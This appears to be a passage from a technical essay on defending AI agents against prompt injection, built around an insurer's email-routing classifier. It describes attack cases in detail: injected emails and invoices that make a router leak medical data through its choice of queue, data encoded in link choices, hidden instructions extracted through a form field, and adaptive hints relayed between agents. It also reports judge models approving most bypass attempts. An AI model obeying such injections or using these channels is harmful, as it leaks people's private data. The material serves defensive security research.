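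Tests of how agents choose tools also show the limits of instructions. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of 544 scenarios. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, also ran 544 scenarios, on eight models, and labelled each tool with its privilege. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models just used the powerful tool later, after the standard ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, but even in the best case it raised the share of scenarios that ended safely from 18.8% to only 51.1%.

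*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check every tool call against rules that list the permitted tools and arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. An injection could fool that model, so a separate program checks whether each update would permit anything new, and any that would needs explicit approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

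*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent covers only tool calls, leaving attacks on text outputs unaddressed, and that its guarantees depend on correct rules. In the insurer's case, Progent would not stop an injected label, since a label is text. It could stop the lookup that makes the label dangerous, if a rule allowed lookups only for the verified sender's policy and only after routing. The code has to control access to the data before the classifier answers, because the label can leak whatever the classifier has already looked up.

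*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also describes limits on the private data an agent can reach as a key defence. It favours controls outside the agent's reasoning that injected text cannot override.

### What the router loses, and deciding what it needs

Withholding the file will send some emails to the wrong queue. In the *AirGapAgent* tests, selecting the data reduced utility by between 0.7 and 10.2 points when there was no attack. The loss for a router could be smaller, because most emails make clear what they are about. The insurer can measure the loss by classifying old emails, for which staff know the right queue, with and without the file. If most of the difference comes from one or two attributes, the developer can move those into fixed rules.

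The classifier also needs an "unclear" label. Without one, it will have to guess which queue suits an email like "Any news?". In one of Cheong and colleagues' tests, three models that lacked an email address similarly made one up in every run. When an email is labelled "unclear", the software can send a stock question asking whether it is about a claim or a payment. *AirGapAgent* includes a comparable step, in which the assistant asks its user before releasing a field that the minimiser withheld.

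*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such systems by false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. Some restrictions cause few of these problems. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are add-ons for agents, and found that 6,590 could do more than their tasks needed. Constraining them removed 89% of the excess actions that the tests had triggered, and the skills still completed their legitimate tasks.

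Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder when there are several reasonable answers. MiniScope, which works out minimal permissions for agents, orders permissions by which ones include others. That order may not identify a single smallest set, so MiniScope assigns penalties to the remaining options to choose among them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best choice is unique. The same paper reports that the developers of ToolPrivBench, the benchmark behind the 544 scenarios, discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Permissions in real systems may therefore be harder to get right than the benchmark suggests.

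The insurer faces a small version of this problem with emails like "Any news?". A rule could settle most of them by checking either whether the sender has an open claim or whether they are waiting for a refund. Neither fact includes the other, so the developer cannot choose between them by least privilege alone. They have to judge which would do less harm if it leaked, and that is probably the pending refund.

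## What does keeping the classifier away from tools prevent?

Taking the policy file out of the prompt achieves little if the classifier can fetch it again. For example, the insurer's developer might remove the file but give the classifier a tool to look up policies when an email like "Any news?" is hard to sort. An injection from the estranged relative can then make the classifier look up the policyholder before it chooses a queue, so its choice can again leak what is in the file.

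Separation closes this gap by making the classifier a quarantined model, which has no tools to fetch anything. Ordinary software, or a privileged model that never reads the email, does any work that needs private records.

### From remote logins to language models

Programmers split software this way long before language models existed. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely. Some of its tasks, such as opening a terminal for a user logging in, need the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine. Before the split, a stranger who exploited a bug in the code that read network traffic could gain those powers.

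Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH's handling of each connection between two processes. An unprivileged child reads everything that comes in from the network. A privileged parent, the monitor, accepts only a short list of requests from the child. The list changes as the login proceeds, and if the child sends a request that isn't currently on it, the monitor shuts down. After the change, about two-thirds of the source code, counting outside libraries, ran without privileges. The split would have limited the damage from several serious bugs in earlier versions, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.

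The monitor's replies need as much care as the list of requests it accepts. The monitor holds the computer's private signing key and signs data for the child without handing over the key. But some of its replies do reveal private data. The child can't read the password database, so it sends the monitor a user name, and the monitor replies whether the name is valid. An attacker who controls the child can therefore check one name. The monitor allows this request only once per connection, so the attacker has to reconnect to check another. The insurer's acknowledgements leak information in a similar way, a little at a time.

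In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a comparable split for assistants that read a user's email and act on it. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use the tools. A quarantined model reads anything an outsider could have written, and the developer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment".

OpenSSH's monitor is ordinary code, which can compare a request from a hijacked child with its list and refuse it. A privileged language model might carry out the request. Willison therefore adds the Controller, ordinary software that passes messages between the two models. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the Controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model receives only the variable's name and outputs an instruction to summarise the variable's contents. The quarantined model writes the summary,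 and the Controller shows it to the user but not to the privileged model.

Willison allows the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model in one case, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and software can check that the output is one of them. An attacker can't fit instructions into a label such as "billing". Routers depend on this exception because the handler needs some information about the email. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "strict privilege separation" for designs in which the privileged model learns nothing from the untrusted text, and treats designs that pass it a restricted message as an extension. A router belongs with the extended designs.

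### A separated router, step by step

Suppose the policyholder forwards the garage's invoice and asks the insurer to pay it. A separated intake system could handle the email like this:

1. The software sends the classifier the email and the queue descriptions, and the request includes no tools. If an injection makes the classifier write out a tool call, the call is only text and nothing runs it.
2. The classifier returns "existing claims". The software accepts only an exact match with a label on its list. Anything else, including a valid label followed by extra words, goes to a member of staff. From then on the software uses its own copy of the label, so none of the classifier's text travels further.
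3. The software looks up the handler for that queue, verifies the sender and issues a credential for this task alone. The credential lets the handler open the sender's claim and pay a repair bill on it, and it expires when the task ends.
4. The handler receives the label, the sender's verified identity and a reference number for the email. If the handler is a privileged model, the software withholds the email and the invoice from it.
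5. The privileged model asks for the amount due. The software has a separate quarantined model read the invoice, and stores the figure. The privileged model can order payment of the stored figure without seeing it, and the software checks the figure against the approved estimate before it pays.

If the handler is a person, the software can show them the whole email beside the file. A claims handler may fall for ordinary fraud, but won't copy out medical records because of an instruction in an invoice.

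The classifier must not be given tools, because a model controlled by an injection can ignore an instruction not to use them. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) built an email assistant whose reading agent could not send email, whatever the model decided, because the platform never gave it the tool.

Each handler's narrow credential limits the damage when an email goes to the wrong queue. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the holder may take, so security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for. If every handler at the insurer shared one master credential, an attacker could use an injection to send the email to whichever handler was easiest to mislead and still reach every file.

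Withholding the text is probably the easiest step to undo by accident. To give the handler more context, a developer might pass along the email's subject line or have the classifier add a sentence explaining its choice. Either would carry an outsider's words to the privileged model. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" from the start, partly because it makes software so complicated that a developer adding a feature could let untrusted text through and waste the effort spent on protection.

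### What three design patterns block

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Three of the patterns apply directly to a router, and each blocks a different path an injection could take.

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses a predefined action in response to a request and never sees the result. For example, a customer-service chatbot might send a link to the customer's last order, or to the settings page for changing a password or payment method. An injection hidden in the order record can't affect the chatbot because it never reads the record. A customer who injects instructions directly can only make it choose a different action from the list.

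A stricter design for the same chatbot uses a list of approved requests. The software compares the customer's message with each one, using numerical representations of their meaning, and carries out the closest request if it is similar enough. An attacker may be able to craft a message that matches the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to carry out. However, the software will block reasonable requests that the developers didn't think of.

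Willison's dual LLM pattern stops untrusted text from choosing which tools the privileged model calls, but an injection can still falsify the values that the quarantined model produces. The garage's invoice could make the quarantined model report £9,000 for a £900 repair, and the privileged model would order the payment without seeing the figure. Only the check against the estimate would catch the error. The quarantined model can also leak whatever the developer lets it read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies. An injection could make that model hide sensitive data in a draft, which the privileged model would send unread.

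Willison acknowledged in 2025 that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses a flaw in the dual LLM design. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and checks at every step that data goes only where it should. In the simplest form of such a check, if the quarantined model sees private notes while drafting a reply, the software has to treat the whole draft as private, so it blocks harmless replies along with malicious ones.

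Context-minimisation removes the sender's words once the system no longer needs them. In one example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an injection that demands a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model writes the quote with only the query and its results in its context, so the demand for a discount is gone. The injection could still have affected the query.

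At the insurer, a model that writes replies about billing could work from the label and the payment record, without the email. This works well when the classifier picks from a short list of labels. A summary in the classifier's own words would be riskier, since an injection might survive in it. For a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting even the model's summary of the symptoms before the chatbot presents the doctor's answer.

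"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends combining patterns, as the separated intake system does. The classifier is an action selector, the handler that pays the garage follows the dual LLM pattern, and the model that writes replies works with a minimised context.

### Comparing read limits with separation

A developer can remove the policy file from the classifier's prompt, remove the classifier's tools, or do both. The table compares what the relative or the garage could learn from the classifier in each case, assuming it obeys their injections.

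| | File in the prompt | File not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup tool** | The route leaks the file, and the tool puts other customers' files within reach. | The classifier fetches the file, and the route leaks it. |
| **No tools** | The route leaks the file, at up to 2.32 bits per email. | The route cannot depend on the file. |

The insurer's original router could read the file but had no tools. It also met the rules that Willison set out in 2023 for any model that mixes untrusted text with private data. Such a model should have no actions that an attacker could abuse, call no service that might leak data, and produce no outgoing links or images. The router still leaked the medical flag. Willison's exception for labels has the same gap. Checking a label against a list protects the privileged model from injected instructions, but the check can't show whether the choice of label depended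 on a secret.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that this kind of design leaks. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys an injection. The agent is insecure if an injection reveals something that no message could get out of the reference agent. So the insurer's router is insecure if an injection reveals the cancer treatment, but not if "Any news?" reveals an open claim, because the reference router reveals that too.

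In one of Dongol's examples, an agent asks a quarantined model a question about a user's private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. The software tags the notes as private and blocks any message that carries private data. Both digits are public constants, so every message passes the check, but an injection in the email can make the answer, and therefore the digit, depend on the notes. The insurer's router with two queues works the same way, with two stock acknowledgements in place of the digits.

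CaMeL has a stricter mode, meant to close this channel, that also tags data with the conditions that led to it. Dongol leaves that mode for future work. In the insurer's case, that mode would probably treat the acknowledgement itself as private and stop the software from sending it.

Removing the file from the classifier's prompt is not enough if the classifier keeps the lookup tool. The software adds whatever the tool returns to the prompt, so the classifier's input still depends on the file and the zero-leak argument no longer applies.

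Restricting the tool helps less than removing it. A tool that opens only the verified sender's record stops the relative's attack but not the garage's, because the garage's injection arrives in the policyholder's own email. Even a tool that returns no private data can help an attacker. Dongol describes an agent that holds a secret and may fetch only a newsletter's web address. An injection could make the agent fetch the newsletter if the secret has a certain value and try a forbidden address otherwise. An attacker who can see whether a request went out would learn whether the secret has that value.

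Giving the classifier a lookup tool as well as the file makes the risk worse. Each email leaks no more through the queue than before, but the attacker can now ask about anyone whose record the tool can open. An injection could also make the classifier run a slow lookup for one answer but not another, so the delay would give the attacker a second signal.

Suppose that a monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol also proves that injected calls then reveal nothing that the reference agent would not, whatever the plan and however the attacker words the injection. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call, that a secret doesn't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't see timing.

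The revocation must also come before the agent reads untrusted text. In another example, the plan revokes the tool for sending messages just after the agent reads an email, and an injected call can get through in between. A router's classifier reads untrusted text from the outset, so it should start with no tools. The theorem covers only injected calls, though. Revoking tools doesn't prevent an injected label, which is a false answer to a question the software asked, so the insurer also needs read limits.

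### The lethal trifecta

A quick check of such a design is whether it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He argues that the reliable defence is to remove one of the three elements, and that external communication is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in June 2026 because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement.

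Read limits remove private data from the classifier. Separating the classifier from tools means it can still read untrusted content, which is its job, but has no tool that could send data out or fetch more of it. The privileged model keeps its private data and its means of communication, but no longer sees untrusted content.

Without tools, the classifier can still communicate externally through its choice of route, but only a couple of bits at a time.

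An attacker who sees enough of a model's choices can learn a lot of data from them. In July 2026 Willison described a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's tool for opening web pages. To stop Claude from putting stolen data into a web address, Anthropic had allowed the tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site whose links each stood for a letter, and Claude revealed its user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner by opening the links that spelled them out. With 26 links to choose from, each choice can reveal up to 4.7 bits, about twice as much as a choice among the insurer's five queues. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had opened.

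Anthropic could remove those links and Claude would still be useful. A router has to send each email somewhere, so the channel that could leak data is harder to remove from a router than from ChatGPT or Claude. It is usually easier to remove the router's access to private data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the trifecta, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

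- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it includes actions that can do harm without sending anything out, such as deleting a record. Meta's example is an assistant that manages an email inbox. It can either read only mail from trusted senders (BC), work without sensitive data (AC), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB).

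The separated router fits the rule if the developer counts each model call as its own session. The classifier has A and, through its choice of route, a weak form of C. The privileged model has B and C. The label that passes between them comes from a fixed list, so it can't carry the email's instructions.

A developer could easily misapply the rule to the original router. Its classifier reads emails (A) and the policy file (B) and has no tools, so it looks like a permitted AB design. But Meta's AB assistant can write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft, whereas the insurer's software automatically answers whoever wrote in. If the acknowledgement counts as external communication, the router has all three properties.

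Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. In *New prompt injection papers*, a November 2025 post, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the AC combination as safe. He argued that untrusted input can cause harmful state changes even when the system has no access to private data. With both defences, the insurer's classifier is an AC design, so an injection can still send an email to the wrong queue.

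Meta recommends supervision, such as a person who approves actions, for an agent that needs all three properties in one session. However, Willison reports an Anthropic study in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused the one clearly dangerous command among the requests they reviewed. A person approving the insurer's routes would find an attack even harder to spot, because an injection can only choose queues that receive ordinary emails every day.

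## How well have separated designs worked in tests, and at what cost?

In the insurer's separated intake, the privileged model can pay the garage using a label, the sender's verified identity and a stored figure. Other jobs need more of what the sender wrote. A model that settles complaints, for example, has to know what went wrong. Every separated design has to let through some information from the untrusted text, and tests can show how the choice of what to let through affects how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the system can still do.

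### Passing on numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) widened Willison's exception for fixed categories in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may pass on only integers, decimals, booleans (yes-or-no values) and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It can send several values, but the developer caps the length of any list because an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long run of numbers. None of these types can hold a sentence, so an injected instruction can't reach the privileged model. The paper on FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of data, had suggested passing on booleans and choices but had not tested the idea.

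Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a separated one:

- **Shopping.** The agent looks for a product that fits a user's request on a simulated shopping site. The attacker hides an injection in a review to drive the agent away from the right product. In the separated version, a quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
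- **Calendar.** The agent arranges a meeting by email, and the other person replies with an injection that asks for the user's calendar. In the separated version, a quarantined model turns the emails into a list of suggested time slots. The privileged model compares the list with the calendar, then books a slot or proposes others.
- **Bug fixing.** The agent reads a bug report and repairs the code. The injection, hidden in the report, asks it to create an unrelated file. In the separated version, a quarantined model returns the type of bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspect places in the code, which it identifies by file number and line number.

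| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated | Task success, ordinary | Task success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Each agent faced only one fixed attack, but a better-worded injection of the same kind would also fail, because the privileged model never receives the injected text. The task success figures are therefore more informative than the zeros for attack success.

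Separation did not reduce the calendar agent's performance, because a list of time slots contains nearly everything it needs from an email. The shopping result is weaker evidence. The simulated site had no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The agent succeeded if it bought the product that matched the request, which it could probably judge from the product description, so reducing the reviews to scores was unlikely to lower its success rate.

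The bug-fixing agent's success rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, meaning it fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the test's real bug reports, in which the reporter's explanation is often essential. The permitted types can convey that a particular line contains an incorrect default value, but not what the value should be. To try to make up for this, they had a planning model, which never saw the report, draft three repair plans. A judge that had read the report then picked one and passed on only its number. They also refined the design on 52 bugs that they kept out of the final test of 180.

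The insurer can expect the same pattern. Claims and billing should lose little, because a queue is chosen from a list and a repair bill is a number. A complaint about how somebody was treated is more like a bug report, so the insurer would do better to give it to a person.

### What the calendar test did not count

Jacob and colleagues measured leaks from the calendar agent by putting the same marker string in every event's description. They counted an attack as successful if the marker appeared in an email from the user's agent. The 0% therefore means that the marker never appeared in those emails. It does not measure what the other person learned about when the user was free.

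When someone proposes a time and the agent accepts or declines it, the answer usually reveals whether the slot is free. Jacob and colleagues don't measure this leak, but their set-up implies an upper limit. Each calendar covered seven days of nine one-hour slots, so it holds at most 63 bits of free-or-busy information, one for each slot. Each calendar had between 10 and 30 events. If every number of events in that range was equally likely, and each event filled one slot at random, the limit falls to about 56 bits, slightly more than the information in four random four-digit PINs.

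An ordinary exchange reveals only a little of this, because it ends when both sides agree on a time. Someone who kept declining the agent's proposals would learn more from every reply.

Separation doesn't help here, because the sender can learn the user's working pattern without an injection. In the separated version, an injection can change only the list of suggested times, and the sender could suggest the same times in an ordinary message. The agent is therefore secure by Dongol's definition, which counts only what an injection reveals beyond what an ordinary message could. Keeping the working pattern private would take another measure, such as a limit on how many time slots the agent will discuss with one person.

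The agent's security also depends on the quarantined model seeing the emails but not the calendar, which would be easy to change. Jacob and colleagues don't restrict what a quarantined model may read, because they reason that it can't choose actions and so can do no harm. But if this one could read the calendar, an injection could make the suggested times depend on the description of a private event. The privileged model would respond to those times, and the sender could infer information about the event from its reply. Restricted types therefore need read limits, as the insurer's labels do.

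*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what calendar assistants give away with no attacker present. Five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, exchanged messages to arrange five meetings. After each meeting, the researchers asked every assistant how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. They expressed the total in slots and subtracted an allowance of five for necessary communication. The seven models still gave away between 3.5 and 19.2 slots' worth per game, a total that can exceed 16 because it adds up what all the other assistants learned. None of the models revealed a private event description, so all of them would have scored perfectly on a test like the marker string.

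Zou and colleagues also ran simple scheduling programs that exchanged only messages in a fixed format, with no free text. They scored these programs differently from the models, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. When moving any calendar entry carried the same penalty, one program arranged every meeting and leaked 25 slots' worth of information, while another leaked nothing but arranged only 46% of meetings. The difference came mostly from how many time slots each program discussed.

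The idea that availability is private predates language models. According to *DisCSPs with Privacy Recast as Planning Problems for Utility-based Agents* (2016), earlier work on automated scheduling measured privacy loss by how much an action changed the number of a participant's possible availabilities.

### Splitting an email assistant in two

Cheng and Tsao let more information pass between agents than Jacob and colleagues did. One agent reads and summarises the emails, and a second agent, which can send email, sees only the summary. In the full design, the summary has fixed fields for the sender, subject, body and any action items, but the body and action item fields can contain free text.

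The attacks came from the public LLMail-Inject contest. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the contest's first phase and ran them against a single agent built on GPT-5 mini. Only 649 succeeded, or 2.83%. They then ran those 649 against three defended versions:

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
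| Two agents, unstructured summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent helped far more than structuring the summary. The results don't show that doing both is better than splitting alone, since a difference of two attacks could easily be chance. Even zero successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks like these.

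The result is limited to attacks like these because the undefended agent determined which attacks were in the test. The contestants had been attacking a single assistant, so unlike someone attacking the split design, they had no reason to write an injection that would survive a summary and then work on a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to their defence.

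The 14.18% is a share of attacks already known to work on this model, so it looks worse than a rate for all attacks would. Cheng and Tsao convert it to 0.40% of the full set, but they did not run the 22,250 attacks that had failed against the single agent, and assume that all of them would also fail against a defended one. The choice of attacks can matter more than the choice of defence. The contest's organisers got 47% against the same model, with a different agent and set of attacks.

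Injected content still reached the summaries in 63.7% of cases in the full design. A filter flagged it, but the researchers let every summary through to measure this. The second agent received the content and didn't act on it, but that depended on the model's behaviour and isn't guaranteed.

The same is true of the contest's hardest task, stealing a figure from another email. Structured summaries alone let 28.3% of those attacks succeed, while both split designs stopped them all. Cheng and Tsao write that isolation blocks this kind of theft "categorically". But the reading agent sees both the attacker's email and the private one, and its summary goes to an agent that can send email. An injection could still succeed if it got the figure into the summary along with a believable reason to send it.

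### Short hints

Hu and colleagues also let free text through, but very little at a time. Their system, Twin Agent, has an Explore Agent that sees all the untrusted text but can't take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent that takes those actions but never sees the text. The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far. At each step, it can send the Safe Agent a hint supplying information that seems to be missing. Hints are limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and a detector screens each one for injections.

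Injections that work on the strongest current models tend to be long. The design relies on this and assumes that nobody can find an injection that is short enough to fit in a hint, evades the detector and works on the Safe Agent.

| Test | Design | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Ordinary agent | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| | Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 0% | 62.5% |
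| AgentDojo (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Ordinary agent | 41.5% | 61.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30.9% |
| | Twin Agent | 0.1% | 62.9% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (GPT-5.2) | Ordinary agent | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 3.3% | 95.0% |

The strictly separated agent fixed no bugs because nothing from the report reached it. Jacob and colleagues got 45.0% on a similar set of bugs with the same model by passing on numbers and choices. Twin Agent did as well as an ordinary agent. A hundred characters is enough to pass on the correct default value. CaMeL might have done slightly better with its usual number of retries, which Hu and colleagues reduced to save money. Its developers reported about 35%.

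On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's success rate on tasks in the workplace chat service Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large loss that is not visible in the average. Its success rate on travel and banking tasks rose by more than 12 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter, cleaner context may help the agent. The defence also roughly doubled the cost of each bug-fixing task.

Unlike Cheng and Tsao, they tested attacks designed to beat their own defence. They used a language model to search for short hints that would persuade the Safe Agent to do something harmful, then planted an injection telling the Explore Agent to relay one of them, which it did every time. The detector stopped most of the hints, and the Safe Agent usually checked the rest against the code and ignored them. But 11 of 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded, whereas none of the fixed attacks had. If each attempt had an independent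 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hu and colleagues reran each of the 11 successful attacks five times, and none worked again. This is encouraging for Twin Agent but casts doubt on part of Cheng and Tsao's result. They included each of their 649 attacks because it had worked once, and they report no second run of the undefended agent. Some of these attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. If so, structured summaries account for less of the drop to 14.18% than it appears.

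Hu and colleagues found that longer hints raised both task success and the success of their adaptive attacks. They offer no formal guarantee. For a difficult task, a developer therefore chooses between typed values, which rule out injected instructions but lose a third of the bugs, and hints, which lose very few tasks but only make injection unlikely.

For private data, the difference is larger still, because a hundred ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 650 bits, compared with 2.32 for a choice among the insurer's five queues. The Explore Agent sees the Safe Agent's history, so it has read any private records that the Safe Agent has opened. An injection could make it put part of a record in a hint, and that part would leak if the Safe Agent then did something visible that depended on the hint. The length limit protects the Safe Agent from persuasion, but 650 bits is more than enough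 for a medical flag or an encryption key.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) assumes that the agent holding the privileges has already gone wrong, perhaps because of an injection. At the insurer, that agent would be a handler. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate written in ordinary code approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit an action as a typed record, with the operation chosen from a fixed list, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a free-form command. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file that the gate checked.

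Jing tested this on 313 cases, including 117 workable attempts to get a dangerous operation past the rules. With no controls, 98.3% of those attempts succeeded. The full set of roles reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where the agent's commands can write, reduced it to 7.7%. A large part of the protection therefore came from a standard operating-system feature rather than from separating roles.

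The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it succeeded, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but for five different attacks, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than they seem.

The system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate refused none of them. The sandbox blocked them because it didn't let the agent write to a temporary folder that the gate allowed. The insurer could make the same mistake if its software allowed the claims handler to pay a bill but issued a credential that didn't cover payments.

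Jing also had three language models judge the actions, with an instruction to seek approval for anything dangerous. GPT-6 Astra let through all 59 of the bypass attempts it judged, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and Claude Opus 5 53. These figures overstate how permissive the models were, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, reasoning that an agent working unsupervised might approve its own request. Claude Opus 5 did not approve everything outright, and asked for confirmation on 28% of its calls about legitimate tasks.

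Running the attacks also exposed four programming errors that reviews of the design had missed. One made part of the gate crash, and the system treated each crash as a refusal, so it appeared stricter than it was. A team that measures only attack success would mistake a broken component for an improvement, which is a good reason to test legitimate tasks too.

### Hijacked actions and inferred facts

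All four studies counted things an agent did or text it copied. Jacob and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent abandoned the right product, created a file or sent the marker string. Cheng and Tsao counted unauthorised emails, Hu and colleagues counted injected instructions the agent carried out, and Jing counted dangerous operations the system permitted. Jing explicitly leaves side channels out of scope.

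The insurer's original router would score 0% on measures like these and still tell the relative about the cancer treatment. Other agents have this problem too. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), existing defences for agents largely overlook private information that an agent's legitimate actions on the web reveal.

Some researchers do measure inference, though mostly from an assistant's written replies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) counts inferred facts as disclosure, along with confirming or denying a sensitive fact. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants with access to a user's personal records answer routine requests, such as a travel coordinator's question about hotel preferences. Another model then read only the reply and guessed the user's private condition. If an assistant asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar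 breakfast, the coordinator may guess that the user has diabetes.

When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guessing model still included it among its top three guesses in 16% to 25%. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them gave the condition away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. They also ran every request without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

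Measured leakage also depends on which model is used as the judge. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tried to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies. They scored each judge by how often it detected a fact that was there minus how often it reported one that wasn't. A general-purpose model that looked for stated or implied secrets scored 0.058. A small model trained on Claude's replies scored 0.319, because it had learned how private data affected Claude's wording. A test that uses only a general-purpose judge would miss most of what a determined observer could learn.

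A router is easier to test than an assistant's prose because it has only a few possible outcomes. The insurer could adapt Huang and colleagues' control by sending the same emails, including known injections, through the system with two versions of a policy file that differ only in the medical flag. If emails reach the queues at different rates for the two versions, the route is leaking the flag. Finding no difference would show only that those injections failed. If the classifier has no access to the file, the insurer can run a stronger test without a model, by checking that the software builds exactly the same prompt with both versions.

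## How can data leave when a model may only pick from fixed options?

A developer may try to make it safe for a model to read private data by restricting what the model can write. The classifier in the insurer's original router could return only one of five labels, but it still leaked the medical flag. Commercial products have had the same problem, usually because the model's choices had some visible effect that the designers had not thought of as output.

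### An assistant that gave only template replies

Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes the security company's test of an assistant inside an administration product. Users could ask it in ordinary language to add an account, search for a device or change a setting. The model sorted each request into a fixed category, called an intent, and picked out details such as the new user's name and email address. The software put the details into a form for the user to check and replied with a template. Requests that matched no intent got a standard help message, so the model wrote none of the chat.

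But the model did write the contents of the form. Praetorian's testers got it to encode its hidden instructions and put them in the email field, while the chat showed the usual template asking them to check the details. The field cut off its contents at about 100 characters, but this only slowed the testers down, because they could repeat the request to get another piece each time. Every intent that filled in a form had the same weakness.

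If the product had only the three intents above, the choice between them and the help message could reveal at most 2 bits per request. The developers had restricted this choice but left the email field open, and its 100 characters could carry about 650 bits.

Routers often extract details too. The insurer's classifier might return the date of an accident and the amount claimed along with the queue, to save the claims team some typing. If the acknowledgement repeats these details, the sender sees them, and each field is an output that needs a strict type. Praetorian recommends enforcing a schema, a definition of what counts as a valid value, on every field a model fills in. Types differ a lot in how much they let through:

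| Field | Permitted values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
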